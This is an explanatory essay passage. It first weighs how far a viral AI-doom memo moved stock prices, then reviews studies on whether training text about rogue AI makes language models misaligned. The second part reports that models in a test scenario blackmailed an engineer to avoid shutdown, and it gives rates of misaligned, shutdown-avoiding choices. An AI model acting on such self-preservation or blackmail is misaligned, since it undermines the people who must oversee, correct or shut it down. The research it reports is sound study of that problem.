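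Other critics were blunter. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarised it as an accusation of ignorance about basic macroeconomics. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank complained about the memo's "vibes-to-substance ratio" but added that the memo might still turn out to be right (PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*).

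### What moved shares on 23 February

On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent, the Nasdaq 1.1 per cent and the Dow 1.7 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the primary reason for the selling.

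Investors had plenty of other reasons to sell. The Associated Press's market report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), doesn't mention Citrini and begins with President Trump's decision on Saturday to raise a new tariff on imports from 10 to 15 per cent. CrowdStrike fell 9.8 per cent after Anthropic released a tool that looks for security flaws, airlines fell because of a snowstorm, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk fell 16.4 per cent in American trading after a disappointing trial. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* attributes IBM's 13 per cent fall to news that Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that many large organisations still use.

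For weeks, investors had also been dumping shares in companies that AI might hurt. On 12 February, ten days before Citrini's memo came out, this selling pushed the S&P 500 down 1.6 per cent (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). That was a bigger fall than the one on the 23rd.

The best evidence for an effect comes from individual companies. McLean (2026), in *Will AI Doom Us All?*, pointed out that Mastercard, DoorDash and the investment firm Blackstone fell much further than the market, although they seemed to have nothing in common except being mentioned in the memo. This is fairly convincing for Mastercard and DoorDash, since a tariff or a COBOL tool does not particularly threaten a card network or a delivery app. It is less convincing for Blackstone. Two other private-equity firms, KKR and Ares, fell by 9 and 7 per cent that day, and investors were already nervous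 about the sector because the lender Blue Owl had limited withdrawals the week before. A proper test would compare the companies in the memo with similar ones it left out.

The size of the loss is uncertain too. McLean puts it at about $700 billion, almost all in the first hour of trading, while PYMNTS estimates $300 billion. Neither figure measures how much of the loss the memo caused. The memo probably hurt the companies it named, and may have added something to a fall that would have happened anyway.

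Van Geelen said he would have charged for the memo if he had expected it to move shares. He thought it had served as a "focus point" for investors who were already worried. That seems right, and it explains how the memo could affect prices without anyone having to believe it. An investor who thinks the scenario is silly still has a reason to sell if they expect others to take it seriously. Daly reports in *The Convergence Problem* that the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*. But in the famous story about that broadcast, listeners took it for news, whereas Citrini's memo carried a disclaimer. Because the memo was about 2028, nobody could correct it the way the Associated Press could deny the false tweet about the White House in 2013.

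### Training models on stories about bad AI

In Gwern's story, the program that becomes Clippy gets the idea from a web page about a rogue AI. Real language models also learn from a great deal of text about rogue AI. Alexander Turner, who has criticized his own power-seeking theorem, warned in 2025 that this might make them misaligned, meaning they act in ways their developers don't want. He called the effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

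Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most of the material about AI removed, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, in which AIs faced with a dangerous choice behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

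The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered the model two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with a goal such as avoiding shutdown. An AI model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, and one question comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans its successor. The artificial documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

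| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered, while the effect of the bad examples was small and didn't carry over. A model that picked at random would score 50 per cent, so even the 51 per cent looks like the score of a model that hasn't learned how an AI should behave, rather than one that prefers to misbehave.

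The harm also did not last through post-training, the further training that companies use to turn a model into a helpful assistant. Afterwards, the model with the extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Harm did persist in some other versions, where they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training. The benefit of the good examples lasted better. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

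These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. The experiment shows that training text about AI can affect models' choices, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the text the researchers removed and the text they added both included news and research as well as stories.

### Anthropic's stories about good AI

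In 2025, Anthropic reported that in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for the cause in Anthropic's own models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They concluded that the safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of an AI acting on its own. In unfamiliar situations, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction.

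Some evidence supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. But Anthropic did not retrain the model without the science fiction, so the fiction's role in the blackmail is still a hypothesis.

The researchers then had a model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and trained other models on the stories. Many of the stories were about difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They described the character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Training on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other bad behaviour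 by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

That is good evidence that stories can help, at least in these tests. It doesn't prove that dystopian stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without its absence being the cause. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account attributes the problem at least as much to gaps in Anthropic's own training.

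Anthropic also found a more efficient remedy than fiction. It got the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests close to zero with a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered. They suspect it was the characters' good mental health, but any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

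Tice and colleagues got weaker results from fiction. They tried old novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion, and thousands of new stories about a virtuous character. Both did much worse than their short, factual-sounding documents about AIs in dangerous situations. This may be because most of a story is plot and scenery, or because the documents closely resembled the test questions. Small models may also be unable to apply the example of Huck's companion to a question about deceiving their developers, while Anthropic's larger models could make this kind of connection.

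Neither study gives developers much reason to exclude *The Adolescence of P-1* from training data. In the first, adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so a story can include the dangerous idea and still be useful for training.
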